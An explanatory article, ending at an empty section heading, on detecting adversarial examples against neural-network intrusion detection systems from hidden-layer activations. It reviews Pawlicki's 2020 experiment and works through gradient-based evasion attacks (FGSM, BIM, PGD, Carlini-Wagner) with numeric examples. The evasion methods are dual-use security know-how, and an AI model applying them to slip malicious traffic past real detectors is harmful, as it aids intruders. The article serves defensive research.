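# Detecting adversarial examples in intrusion detection systems from hidden-layer neuron activations

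## Intrusion detection, adversarial examples and hidden-layer activations

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or a computer for attacks. Many such systems raise an alarm when traffic matches a signature, which is a stored pattern of a known attack. Pawlicki (2020), in *The Application of Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, points out that accurate signatures cause very few false alarms but are no help against new attacks and can miss slightly altered versions of known ones. Anomaly-based systems model normal traffic and raise an alarm when traffic departs from that model. They can catch some new attacks but raise more false alarms, because normal traffic also changes.

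Machine learning can produce systems that recognise more than a fixed list of patterns. Engineers collect a large number of connections labelled as attack or benign, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its labels mostly match the correct ones. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary traffic and still fail badly on an adversarial example, which is an input altered by a small, calculated amount so that a model is likely to misclassify it. Researchers first noticed the problem in image recognition, where the alteration can be too small for a person to see. In security, an attacker could change a malicious input slightly so that the system lets it through. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attacker defeats the purpose of a malware classifier if slight changes leave the malware working but get it labelled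 benign.

One defence leaves the IDS unchanged and adds a second model, the detector, which uses the outputs of the IDS's neurons to classify an input as adversarial or not. The easiest way to see what those outputs are and why an attack disturbs them is to follow a single connection through the network.

### From a connection to a label

A neural network takes numbers as input, so software first converts each connection into a flow, a list of numerical features such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes it carried. Some raw fields can't be used as they are. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) removed flow identifiers and timestamps, which do not carry over to new traffic. They kept only the geographic region from the destination address and derived the application protocol from the destination port. Protocols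 have no numerical order, so they gave each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest (one-hot encoding). They also rescaled the numerical features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each flow became a vector of 123 numbers.

The rescaling helps the network train, because a network trains poorly when one feature, such as a byte count, can run into the millions while another stays between 0 and 1. It also puts the size of an attack in the same unit for every feature, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation whether the feature measures bytes or seconds.

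Researchers mostly train and test these systems on public datasets. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of an older dataset, KDD'99, with 41 features per record and traffic that was already more than twenty years old when Pawlicki wrote. CICIDS2017 has more than 80 features per flow and covers five days of traffic, in which its makers imitated the behaviour of 25 users and launched attacks on four of the days. Pawlicki lists UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, among the benchmarks that researchers have used to test deep networks. None of these datasets perfectly represents live traffic. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CICIDS2017 because most of the eleven earlier datasets it examined were out of date and unreliable, according to its *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry, *CIC IDS2017*, lists papers from 2021 and 2022 about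 errors in CICIDS2017 itself.

The network itself is a chain of layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. With W for a layer's weights, b for its biases and a for the outputs of the layer before, the layer computes

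max(0, W·a + b)

for each of its neurons. The features feed the first hidden layer, its outputs feed the next, and nothing flows backwards, hence the name feed-forward network. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For an IDS with two labels and logits z,

p(attack) = exp(z_attack) / (exp(z_attack) + exp(z_benign)),

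and the IDS assigns the label with the higher probability.

In *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha (2023) built an IDS for NSL-KDD with only two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each. A researcher can record each neuron's output for a given flow in a list called the activation vector. In Debicha's network, the hidden layers alone would supply 1,024 entries.

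Two features and two neurons are enough to work an example by hand. Call the features x₁ and x₂, and let the neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 3x₂ − x₁).

The IDS raises an alarm if h₁ − h₂ is above 0. For a malicious flow with features (0.35, 0.30), the first neuron gives 1.40 − 0.60 = 0.80 and the second gives 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The difference is 0.25, so the IDS raises an alarm. With h₁ and h₂ as the two logits, softmax gives an attack probability of only about 56%.

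### Four ways to alter a flow

Attacks on a neural network use the loss function it was trained with. The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the network does on an input x whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attacker chooses these changes using the gradient ∇ₓJ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases.

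Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every feature by the same amount, ε (epsilon):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

In the two-neuron IDS, both activations are above 0 near this flow, so the alarm score h₁ − h₂ simplifies to 5x₁ − 5x₂. Because the true label is attack, the loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With ε = 0.05, it changes each feature by 0.05, and the flow becomes (0.30, 0.35). The activations become 0.50 and 0.75, so the score drops to −0.25 and the IDS raises no alarm.

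The alteration changes the pair of activations from (0.80, 0.55) to (0.50, 0.75). A useful detector has to flag the second pair without comparing it to the first, because it receives only the altered flow. If ordinary benign flows often produce activations close to (0.50, 0.75), a detector that flags this pair will also flag those flows. The approach depends on altered flows producing combinations of activations that ordinary flows seldom produce, which is at least more plausible with hundreds of neurons than with two.

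Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such a small step to many small changes that all push the score in the same direction. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, an FGSM step changes the score by ε·m·n. In the example, that is 0.05 × 5 × 2 = 0.5, which moves the score from 0.25 to −0.25. With 41 inputs and weights of the same average size, the same step would move the score by 10.25. Random noise of the same size is far less damaging because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is close enough to linear for the explanation to hold. With ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, FGSM made a simple classifier of handwritten digits wrong 99.9% of the time.

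elShehaby and Matrawy found something similar in network traffic. Across roughly 2,200 model configurations, the share of successful attacks climbed steeply as they went up to 123 features, after an initial dip between 12 and 30 in several configurations. This fits the linear explanation, though it does not isolate it. Their smaller feature sets contained the most informative features, so the models differed in more than the number of inputs.

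A single FGSM step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and in a real network the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore proposed the basic iterative method (BIM). It takes small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

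x₀ = x
xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) ).

With α = 0.02, the flow in the example moves to (0.33, 0.32), then to (0.31, 0.34), where it already evades the IDS. A third step would take it to (0.29, 0.36), but clipping limits it to (0.30, 0.35). On photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterative method made finer changes than FGSM and fooled the classifier more often, up to a fairly large ε. At larger values FGSM caught up, mainly by distorting the pictures so much that people could not recognise them either.

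Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π stands for projection: if a step leaves the region of allowed changes, the method moves the point to the nearest place inside. When the rule is that no feature may change by more than ε, projection and clipping come to the same thing. The practical difference from BIM is that PGD starts from a random point inside the allowed region, and an attacker can run it again from other points. That guards against a search that stalls on a minor peak of the loss.

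Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks that use only gradients will not find much better solutions than PGD does. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, and they acknowledge that isolated peaks with higher loss may exist. In the two-neuron IDS, the score is linear throughout the allowed region, so every start leads to (0.30, 0.35).

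FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a budget and do as much damage as it allows. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that alters the label. Their best-known attack measures size by the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (The limit ε in FGSM is an L∞ distance, the largest change to any single feature.) Writing δ for the change, the attack minimises

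‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

For an IDS, with benign as the label the attacker is after, f is

f(x′) = max( z_attack(x′) − z_benign(x′), −κ ).

As long as the attack logit is ahead, f is positive and adds to the total. The constant c sets how heavily f is weighted against the size of the change. If c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the flow and the attack fails, while a c that is too large lets the attack succeed but changes the flow more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that succeeds. In their comparison of methods, they used 20 rounds of search per input with 10,000 optimisation steps per round, whereas FGSM takes a single step. To keep the features between 0 and 1, they write x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always stays in that range, and optimise over w.

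The remaining parameter, κ (kappa), sets a safety margin. With κ = 0, the search can stop as soon as the label changes. In the example, that happens at (0.325, 0.325), where both activations equal 0.65 and the score is exactly 0. The L2 distance from the original flow is about 0.035, half the FGSM distance. With κ = 0.25, the search continues until the benign logit leads by 0.25, and arrives at (0.30, 0.35), the same point FGSM reached. So the method and its settings both affect the activations that a detector receives. A detector that has learned to flag activation pairs near (0.50, 0.75) may well miss (0.65, 0.65).

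Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of the methods they describe guarantees a misclassification, yet they call every output an adversarial image. Work on intrusion detection often follows the same convention, so a second term is needed. An evading sample is an adversarial example that the IDS labels benign. In the BIM run above, the altered flow after the first step, (0.33, 0.32), has a score of 0.05. The IDS still raises an alarm, so this flow is not an evading sample.

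### What the attacker has to know

All four formulas need gradients or logits from the network under attack, which an outsider does not normally have. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and receive outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or knowing which features the system computes and having data that resemble the training data. NIST calls knowledge of the features an important assumption in fields such as cybersecurity, where software extracts features before passing them to the model.

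elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately assume white-box access to the IDS as a worst case. They call this assumption highly unrealistic because an organisation runs its IDS internally, and outsiders can neither inspect it nor query it freely.

An attacker without access to the internals of an IDS can still build a substitute. Pawlicki tested this by splitting NSL-KDD into three parts, training an IDS on the first, using that IDS to label the second, and training a new network on those labels. On the 37,791 records in the third part, the original IDS made 154 mistakes and the copy made 215. An attacker can use the gradients of such a close copy to create adversarial examples that may also fool the original. Carlini and Wagner describe this transfer between models as a well-known property.

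Pawlicki's copy was made in a grey-box setting by NIST's definitions, since the copier had records from the same dataset in the same format. Pawlicki notes that the experiment assumed some initial knowledge. In a live network, the only visible response might be that the system cuts off somebody's access, so collecting tens of thousands of labels would be slow.

An attacker could know every weight of the IDS without knowing that a second model, the detector, takes its activations as input. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool both models. NIST's definition of white-box includes knowledge of any defences, but Debicha uses the term for an attacker who knows the internal architecture of the IDS's network. An experiment that reports "white-box attacks" in this narrower sense may not have tested a detector against an adaptive attacker.

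### How far accuracy falls

Debicha's thesis shows how much adversarial attacks can damage an undefended IDS. Debicha trained a network with two layers of 512 neurons on 80% of the 125,973 records in NSL-KDD's main training file and tested it on the other 20%. On unaltered test data, its accuracy, the share of all records it labelled correctly, was 99.61%. Debicha then attacked the test data with white-box FGSM, BIM and PGD, raising ε step by step. FGSM reduced accuracy to 14.13%, while BIM and PGD both reduced it to 8.85%, as might be expected of two such similar attacks.

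These figures are for strong attacks, and Debicha concludes that the IDS fails "with sufficient distortion". The accuracy figures also cover both labels, and the test set had 13,468 normal records and 11,725 attack records. If Debicha had altered only the attack records, the IDS would still have labelled nearly all the normal ones correctly, and accuracy could not have fallen much below 53%. The experiment must therefore have altered normal records too, and some of the errors are false alarms on them. A real intruder seldom has a reason to make harmless traffic look malicious.

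The figures still give a minimum for the number of attacks that got through. At 8.85% accuracy, the IDS labelled about 2,230 test records correctly. Even if all of those were attacks, it missed 81% of the attack records. The same calculation for FGSM gives just under 70%. These minimum rates are already a severe failure, at least against an attacker who can set the features directly without having to send packets that produce them.

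### Recall, precision and false alarms

High accuracy can also hide poor detection of rare attacks. In an early run on one day of CICIDS2017, Pawlicki had 43,171 benign flows and two kinds of attack, with 820 and 574 flows. Labelling every flow benign would have given an accuracy of almost 97%. The network reached 99.36% but found only 54% of the rarer attack's flows.

A confusion matrix avoids the problem by counting each kind of outcome separately. Here are the counts for the original IDS in Pawlicki's copying experiment:

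| | IDS raises an alarm | IDS labels the flow benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 17,512 (true positives) | 76 (false negatives) |
| Benign | 78 (false positives) | 20,125 (true negatives) |

Recall, which some papers call the detection rate, is the share of real positives that the model flags. Here it is 17,512 out of 17,588, or 99.57%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 17,512 out of 17,590, or 99.56%. The false alarm rate is the share of negatives that the model flags by mistake, here 78 out of 20,203, or 0.39%.

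The same formulas apply to a detector, but a positive is now an adversarial sample. Everything else is a negative, including an unaltered attack. If the detector flags one, that counts as a false alarm, even though the flow is malicious and the IDS should catch it.

Recall also depends on which adversarial examples the test set includes. Suppose an attack method produces 1,000 adversarial examples, of which 100 evade the IDS. A detector that flags only the other 900 has a recall of 90%, even though it misses every example that the IDS would have let through.

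## The 2020 experiment with five classifiers on 102 activations

Pawlicki, Choras and Kozik (2020), in *Defending network intrusion detection systems against adversarial evasion attacks*, trained five kinds of detector on the activations of a small IDS. The two best, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour rule, flagged 99% of the adversarial samples in the test set, but only about one in nine of their alarms was correct. The article appeared in *Future Generation Computer Systems*, and Pawlicki's doctoral thesis from the same year describes the same experiment. The English version of the thesis explains some of the experiment's choices only briefly, and Pawlicki (2020), in *Zastosowanie Metod Uczenia Maszynowego do Wykrywania Ataków Sieciowych*, explains more of them in Polish.

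The article and the thesis agree on the main result, a recall of 0.99 for the random forest and the nearest-neighbour rule. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) summarises the article as a test of four attacks and five classifiers and reports this recall. An earlier review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), reports the same result. The agreement covers only recall, and the attack counts and precision figures come from the thesis.

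### Four quarters of one dataset

Pawlicki split CICIDS2017 into four stratified parts, A to D, so that each had a proportional share of every kind of attack. The class counts in the Polish thesis add up to 2,180,231 flows and part B contained 545,058, so the parts must have been equal quarters. Pawlicki trained the IDS on part A, tested it on part B, and then built the detectors' training data from part B and their test data from part D. Pawlicki also set part C aside for testing, but describes building the test set only from part D, and the number of flows in that set is consistent with a single quarter.

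The separation matters because a network often responds more confidently to flows from its own training set than to new ones. A detector trained on those responses might learn to recognise traffic the network was trained on rather than unaltered traffic.

The dataset labels many kinds of attack, but Pawlicki merged them into one class, so the IDS only had to tell attacks from benign traffic. Three kinds make up more than 92% of the attack flows in the dataset: DoS Hulk (a tool floods a web server with requests), port scans, and distributed denial-of-service attacks (many machines flood one target). The dataset has only 42 flows of SQL injection, which passes unauthorized commands to a database, and 11 of Heartbleed.

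The IDS had three hidden layers, with 40, 40 and 20 ReLU neurons, and two softmax outputs. It trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and adjusted its weights after every 100 flows. On part B its accuracy was 0.9827. It detected 97% of the attacks, missing roughly 4,000 of the 139,675 unaltered attack flows, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Elsewhere in the Polish thesis, a random forest that classified CICIDS2017 flows directly reached an accuracy of 0.9987, even though it had to identify the type of attack. But this type of detector could not be used with a random forest, which has no neurons.

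### Making 5,588 adversarial samples

Pawlicki drew 1,397 attack flows at random from part B, or 1% of the attack flows there. Before the flows were altered, the IDS caught 1,353 of them and missed 44. A random draw of this size would contain, on average, about 1,290 flows of the three common kinds, five botnet flows and eleven web attacks, so the experiment is mainly a test on floods and port scans.

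Each of the 1,397 flows then went through four methods: BIM, PGD, FGSM and the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. That made 4 × 1,397 = 5,588 adversarial samples. Some of the alterations pushed features below zero. A flow can't last a negative time or contain a negative number of packets, so Pawlicki replaced the negative values with zeros to keep the test realistic. Here is how many of the 1,397 flows the IDS labelled benign in each case:

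| Method | Before the reset to zero | After the reset to zero | Share after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 44 | – | 3.1% |
| BIM | 1,351 | 1,296 | 92.8% |
| PGD | 1,351 | 1,296 | 92.8% |
| FGSM | 1,303 | 1,324 | 94.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 354 | 59 | 4.2% |

The thesis gives the "before" column only as differences: 55 more evading samples for BIM and for PGD, 295 more for Carlini-Wagner and 21 fewer for FGSM. The Polish wording could also mean that the reset caused these changes, in which case 354 Carlini-Wagner samples would have evaded the IDS afterwards. But the English version describes the reset as making the attacks somewhat less effective and attributes the extra evasions to the original samples, so the number after the reset is much more likely to be 59.

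On this reading, the reset made little difference to three of the methods but removed five-sixths of the Carlini-Wagner samples that had evaded the IDS. The 59 that remained are only 15 more than the IDS missed with no alteration. Pawlicki doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible explanation is that Carlini and Wagner's attack, without a safety margin, can stop just past the point where the label changes. Take a flow with an alarm score of 0.25, like the one in the two-neuron IDS. Suppose the attack lowers the score to −0.01, and 0.03 of that reduction comes from pushing a packet count below zero. Setting the count back to zero brings the score up to 0.02, so the IDS raises an alarm. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, so it can lower the score further. If it had taken the same flow to −0.25, the same reset would leave the score at −0.22, and the flow would still evade the IDS.

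The small gain for FGSM may occur because its single step can be too long, and setting some features back to zero shortens it.

Even before the reset, only a quarter of the Carlini-Wagner samples evaded the IDS, which is a poor result for a method that can take thousands of steps on a single input. A short search or a badly chosen range for the constant c could explain it, but neither version of the thesis gives these settings. Both versions also omit ε, the step size, the number of iterations, the safety margin κ and the scaling of the features. They mention α = 1 when explaining BIM, but this is the step that Kurakin and colleagues used on images, where it changes a pixel's value by 1.

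Carlini and Wagner's own formulation keeps every feature between 0 and 1, so the software used in this experiment must have allowed a wider range to produce negative values. elShehaby and Matrawy rescaled their features to a mean of 0, but the features here were probably not rescaled that way, because a negative value would then be merely below average and not unrealistic.

Without ε and the scaling, a reader can't tell how large the alterations were. A larger alteration usually fools the IDS more often, but it also tends to move the activations further from those of ordinary traffic, which makes detection easier. There is weak evidence that the alterations were large. FGSM did about as well as the two iterative methods, and on photographs Kurakin and colleagues found that it did so only at fairly large values of ε. FGSM might instead have done well here because the IDS is so close to linear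 that a single step is enough.

BIM and PGD gave identical counts before and after the reset. If PGD ran without its usual random start, the two methods may well have produced the same samples. The 5,588 adversarial samples would then contain at most 4,191 different ones.

Pawlicki assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the IDS. All four attack methods targeted only the IDS. The thesis cites Carlini and Wagner's demonstration that an attacker can fool a second classifier along with the first, but the experiment does not include such an adaptive attacker.

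### Recording the activations

Pawlicki then ran the samples through the IDS and recorded the output of every neuron, 100 in the three hidden layers and 2 in the softmax layer. The two softmax outputs always add up to 1, so the second adds no information to the first. But they're useful to a detector because they show which label the IDS assigned and how confidently. For instance, a detector can learn that a confident "benign" label is suspicious when the hidden activations are typical of a flood.

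Pawlicki says that the method differs from earlier ones by using every layer, and that this is practical because an IDS can work well with fairly few layers. Image networks are usually much larger, and detectors for them have often used only some of the activations. The one in *RAID* (2020) was a forest of 32 trees that took 64 randomly selected neurons as input, and ERCIM News' *Detecting adversarial inputs by looking in the black box* describes a nearest-neighbour search in a single layer.

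The detectors' training set had two classes of equal size. All 5,588 altered flows from part B carried the label "adversarial", including the 1,613 that the IDS had still classified as attacks. For the other class, Pawlicki drew 5,588 flows at random from the rest of part B. Going by the proportions in part B, that class would contain about 4,170 benign flows and 1,420 unaltered attacks. To do well on this data, a detector has to distinguish altered attacks from unaltered ones, not just recognise attack traffic.

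Flows from part D went through the same steps, except for the balancing. The test set therefore contained 5,588 adversarial samples among 549,249 flows, or about 1%, whereas half of the training set was adversarial. The evasion counts in the table above are for part B. The thesis doesn't report how many of the altered flows from part D evaded the IDS.

### How a forest and a neighbour rule classify an activation vector

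A random forest consists of decision trees, and a decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, each on a single neuron. Six invented activation pairs from the two-neuron IDS are enough to build one:

| Flow | h₁ | h₂ | Label for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.10 | 1.00 | non-adversarial |
| Benign | 0.20 | 0.90 | non-adversarial |
| Altered attack | 0.50 | 0.75 | adversarial |
| Altered attack | 0.55 | 0.70 | adversarial |
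| Ordinary attack | 0.80 | 0.55 | non-adversarial |
| Ordinary attack | 0.90 | 0.40 | non-adversarial |

The training algorithm tries many thresholds on each neuron and keeps the one that leaves the two labels least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity,

1 − p² − q²,

where p and q are the shares of the two labels in a group. It is 0 when a group contains only one label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. The six pairs start with an impurity of 1 − (2/6)² − (4/6)² = 0.44. A split at h₁ = 0.35 puts the two benign flows in a group of their own, with an impurity of 0. The other four flows are evenly mixed, with an impurity of 0.5. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is now 0.33. Splitting the mixed group at h₁ = 0.675 separates the altered attacks from the ordinary ones and brings the impurity down to 0. The finished tree flags any flow whose h₁ is above 0.35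 and no higher than 0.675.

A single tree depends heavily on the examples it was trained on. The Carlini-Wagner flow from the two-neuron example had activations (0.65, 0.65), just inside the flagged range. With a slightly different set of ordinary attacks, the upper threshold could easily have been 0.64, and the tree would have missed this flow. A random forest reduces this dependence by growing many trees. Each tree is trained on its own random draw from the training data, and each split can use only a small random subset of the neurons. A common choice would be the square root of the number of neurons, or about 10 of the 102 per split. The trees then make different mistakes, and the forest assigns the label that most trees predict.

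A nearest-neighbour rule works by comparison. It stores all the training vectors with their labels, and for a new vector it finds the closest ones. With activations a and b for two flows, the usual measure is the straight-line distance

d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀₂ − b₁₀₂)² ).

The rule then labels the flow by majority vote among the k nearest stored vectors. In the two-neuron example, the vector closest to (0.65, 0.65) is the altered attack at (0.55, 0.70), at a distance of 0.11. The next two, one altered and one ordinary, are both 0.18 away. The rule therefore labels the flow adversarial with k = 1 and, by two votes to one, with k = 3. One more ordinary attack at (0.70, 0.60), 0.07 away, would have reversed the result for k = 1.

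Nearest-neighbour search is sensitive to the scale of the activations. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a neuron whose outputs run into the hundreds can dominate the distances, while the softmax outputs, which stay between 0 and 1, hardly affect them. Decision trees don't have this problem, because a threshold depends only on the order of the values. Pawlicki mentions no rescaling of the activations before the nearest-neighbour search.

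A finished tree also takes less computation, since it needs only a short series of comparisons per flow. A plain nearest-neighbour search has to measure each flow's distance to all 11,176 training vectors, or about 6.1 billion distances for this test set. Indexing can reduce that number, though it tends to help less when the vectors are long. The thesis gives no running times for either detector, so it is hard to judge whether the neighbour rule could keep up with a busy network.

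### Precision and recall of the five detectors

The other three detectors were a neural network, AdaBoost and a support vector machine (SVM). The network had hidden layers of 51, 51 and 25 ReLU neurons and, like the IDS, was trained for 10 epochs in batches of 100. AdaBoost builds a series of simple classifiers, each giving more weight to the training examples that earlier ones got wrong. An SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. The boundary is flat in the simplest version, but a kernel function can make it curve.

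Pawlicki reports these results on the test set. The false alarm rates follow from the recall on the non-adversarial class:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.06 | 0.91 | 15% |
| Random forest | 0.11 | 0.99 | 9% |
| AdaBoost | 0.07 | 0.90 | 12% |
| SVM | 0.11 | 0.79 | 7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.11 | 0.99 | 9% |

The forest and the neighbour rule each missed about 30 to 80 of the 5,588 adversarial samples, allowing for rounding, while the SVM missed about 1,170. In the thesis, the forest and the neighbour rule have the same figures to two decimals for both classes, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either for detection.

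Ranking the classifiers by accuracy would have given a different order. Accuracy was 0.8506 for the neural network, 0.8766 for AdaBoost and 0.9124 for the forest, but about 0.93 for the SVM, which missed the most adversarial samples. About 99% of the test flows were non-adversarial, so a low false alarm rate raises accuracy far more than a high recall does. The forest's figures are slightly inconsistent, because an accuracy of 0.9124 and a recall of 0.99 imply a precision of 0.10, while the thesis reports 0.11. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion and may come from two separate runs.

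Pawlicki concludes that the method detects 99% of the attacks but produces a large share of false positives. How serious the false positives are depends on how common adversarial traffic is. The recall is also harder to interpret because it pools all four attack methods, including Carlini-Wagner, which seldom fooled the IDS.

### Why the forest and the neighbour rule may have done best

The thesis reports which detectors did best but doesn't test why, so any explanation is conjecture. Adversarial activations may form several separate clusters with ordinary traffic in between. Similarly, in the six invented pairs, the altered attacks lie between the benign flows and the ordinary attacks, so no single straight line can separate them from the other four pairs. Two thresholds on one neuron can, and so can a comparison with the nearest stored pair. Real data would have more clusters, since the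 activations of a flood, a port scan and a web page visit presumably differ and each attack method shifts them in its own way. An SVM with a flat boundary would separate such clusters poorly. A curved boundary could work better, but the thesis doesn't name the kernel.

The Carlini-Wagner samples may account for much of the difference. The forest missed at most 84 samples, so it flagged at least 94% of the 1,397 Carlini-Wagner samples even if all its misses were among them. Most of these samples had changed so little that the IDS probably still labelled them attacks, as it did in part B, and their activations were presumably close to those of ordinary attacks. A forest can isolate small pockets with a few extra splits, and a neighbour rule needs only one or a few close examples, but a smoother boundary would tend to put the altered and unaltered flows on the same side. The SVM missed about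 1,170 samples, few enough that all of them could be Carlini-Wagner samples, and the same is true of AdaBoost and the neural network. Pawlicki doesn't report recall separately for the four attack methods, so this can't be checked.

The neural-network detector may have stopped training too early. With 11,176 training vectors in batches of 100, its ten epochs gave about 1,120 weight updates. The IDS, with the same settings and a much larger training set, had about 54,500. Without a longer run, it would be premature to conclude that neural networks are worse at this task. The detector's first two layers each had 51 neurons, half the number of recorded activations, and nothing in the thesis indicates that Pawlicki tried other sizes.

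The thesis gives even less detail about the remaining detectors. It omits the number and depth of the trees in the forest, the number of stages in AdaBoost and the value of k, any of which could change the ranking. For example, a forest of shallow trees can't isolate small pockets, and a neighbour rule with a large k smooths them over. The thesis also reports only one set of results per detector, with no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary. Still, the lead over AdaBoost is nine points of recall, or about 500 samples, which is probably too many to be due to chance in one draw.

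The stratified split could also favour these two methods. It puts flows from the same kind of attack, and often from the same run of an attack tool, in both the training and the test data. A tool that floods a server sends thousands of similar requests, so many test flows probably have a near copy in part B. Near copies altered by the same method should have similar activations, which helps a classifier that looks up the closest stored example. Deep trees can benefit in much the same way. Repeating the experiment with CICIDS2017 split by day or by attack run would remove most of the near copies and show how much of the 0.99 recall depends on them.

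## What a recall of 0.99 means when adversarial traffic is rare

A stricter split might lower the random forest's recall. Even if recall stayed at 0.99, it would measure only the share of adversarial samples the detector catches, and operators also have to act on false alarms. In Pawlicki's test, false alarms outnumbered correct ones by almost nine to one.

### Counting the forest's alarms

Pawlicki reports rates and class sizes for the detectors but not the number of right and wrong decisions, which can be estimated from those figures. The test set had 5,588 adversarial samples and 543,661 others. With a recall of 0.99, the forest flagged about 5,530 of the adversarial samples and missed about 60. Its accuracy of 91.24% implies about 48,110 errors, and subtracting the misses leaves about 48,060 false alarms.

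| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 5,530 | 60 |
| Non-adversarial | 48,060 | 495,600 |

These counts give a false alarm rate of 8.8% and a precision of 0.103. The thesis reports a precision of 0.11, and no set of counts fits all the published figures. For precision to round to 0.11, there could be at most about 47,400 false alarms, over 600 fewer than the accuracy implies.

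*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt such rates for published intrusion detectors without inferring missing counts from rounded accuracy, precision and recall. This caution is reasonable, because if the false alarm rate were known only as "9%", the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 46,200 to 51,600. Here the class sizes and the four-digit accuracy narrow the range a lot, but the table is still an approximation.

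### Precision at different prevalences

Suppose N flows pass through the detector and a share p of them, the prevalence, is adversarial. With recall r, the detector raises r·p·N correct alarms. With false alarm rate f, it raises f·(1 − p)·N false ones. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = r·p / ( r·p + f·(1 − p) ).

For the forest, with r = 0.99 and f = 0.09, this gives:

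| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 91 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 909 |

The detector is the same in every row. A test on a balanced set, like the one Pawlicki used for training, would have given a precision of 0.92.

Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

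correct alarms / false alarms = (r / f) · p / (1 − p).

For the forest, r / f is 11, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a flow is adversarial by 11. That is fairly strong evidence, but if only one flow in 10,000 is adversarial, the odds after an alarm are still about 1 to 900.

For half the alarms to be correct, r·p must equal f·(1 − p), so the false alarm rate has to be

f = r·p / (1 − p).

When adversarial traffic is rare and recall is close to 1, half of the detector's alarms are correct if its false alarm rate is almost the same as the prevalence. That means a false alarm rate of about 1% at a prevalence of 1%, and about one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary flows at a prevalence of 0.01%. The forest's rate is about 9%, which is 9 times too high at the first prevalence and about 900 times too high at the second. At a prevalence of 1%, perfect recall would raise its precision only from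 0.100 to 0.101.

Adversarial flows made up 1% of Pawlicki's test because of how many attack flows Pawlicki altered, and they are presumably far rarer in real networks. If one flow in 1,000 were an attack and the attackers altered one attack in 100, 0.001% of flows would be adversarial, and the forest would raise about 9,000 false alarms for every correct one.

Other test sets contain an even larger share of adversarial samples. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested a detector on about 1.47 million flows, of which 205,224 (14%) were adversarial. At that prevalence, Pawlicki's forest would have a precision of 0.64. So precision figures from two studies are comparable only if the prevalence is the same or the reader converts them with the formula.

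### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

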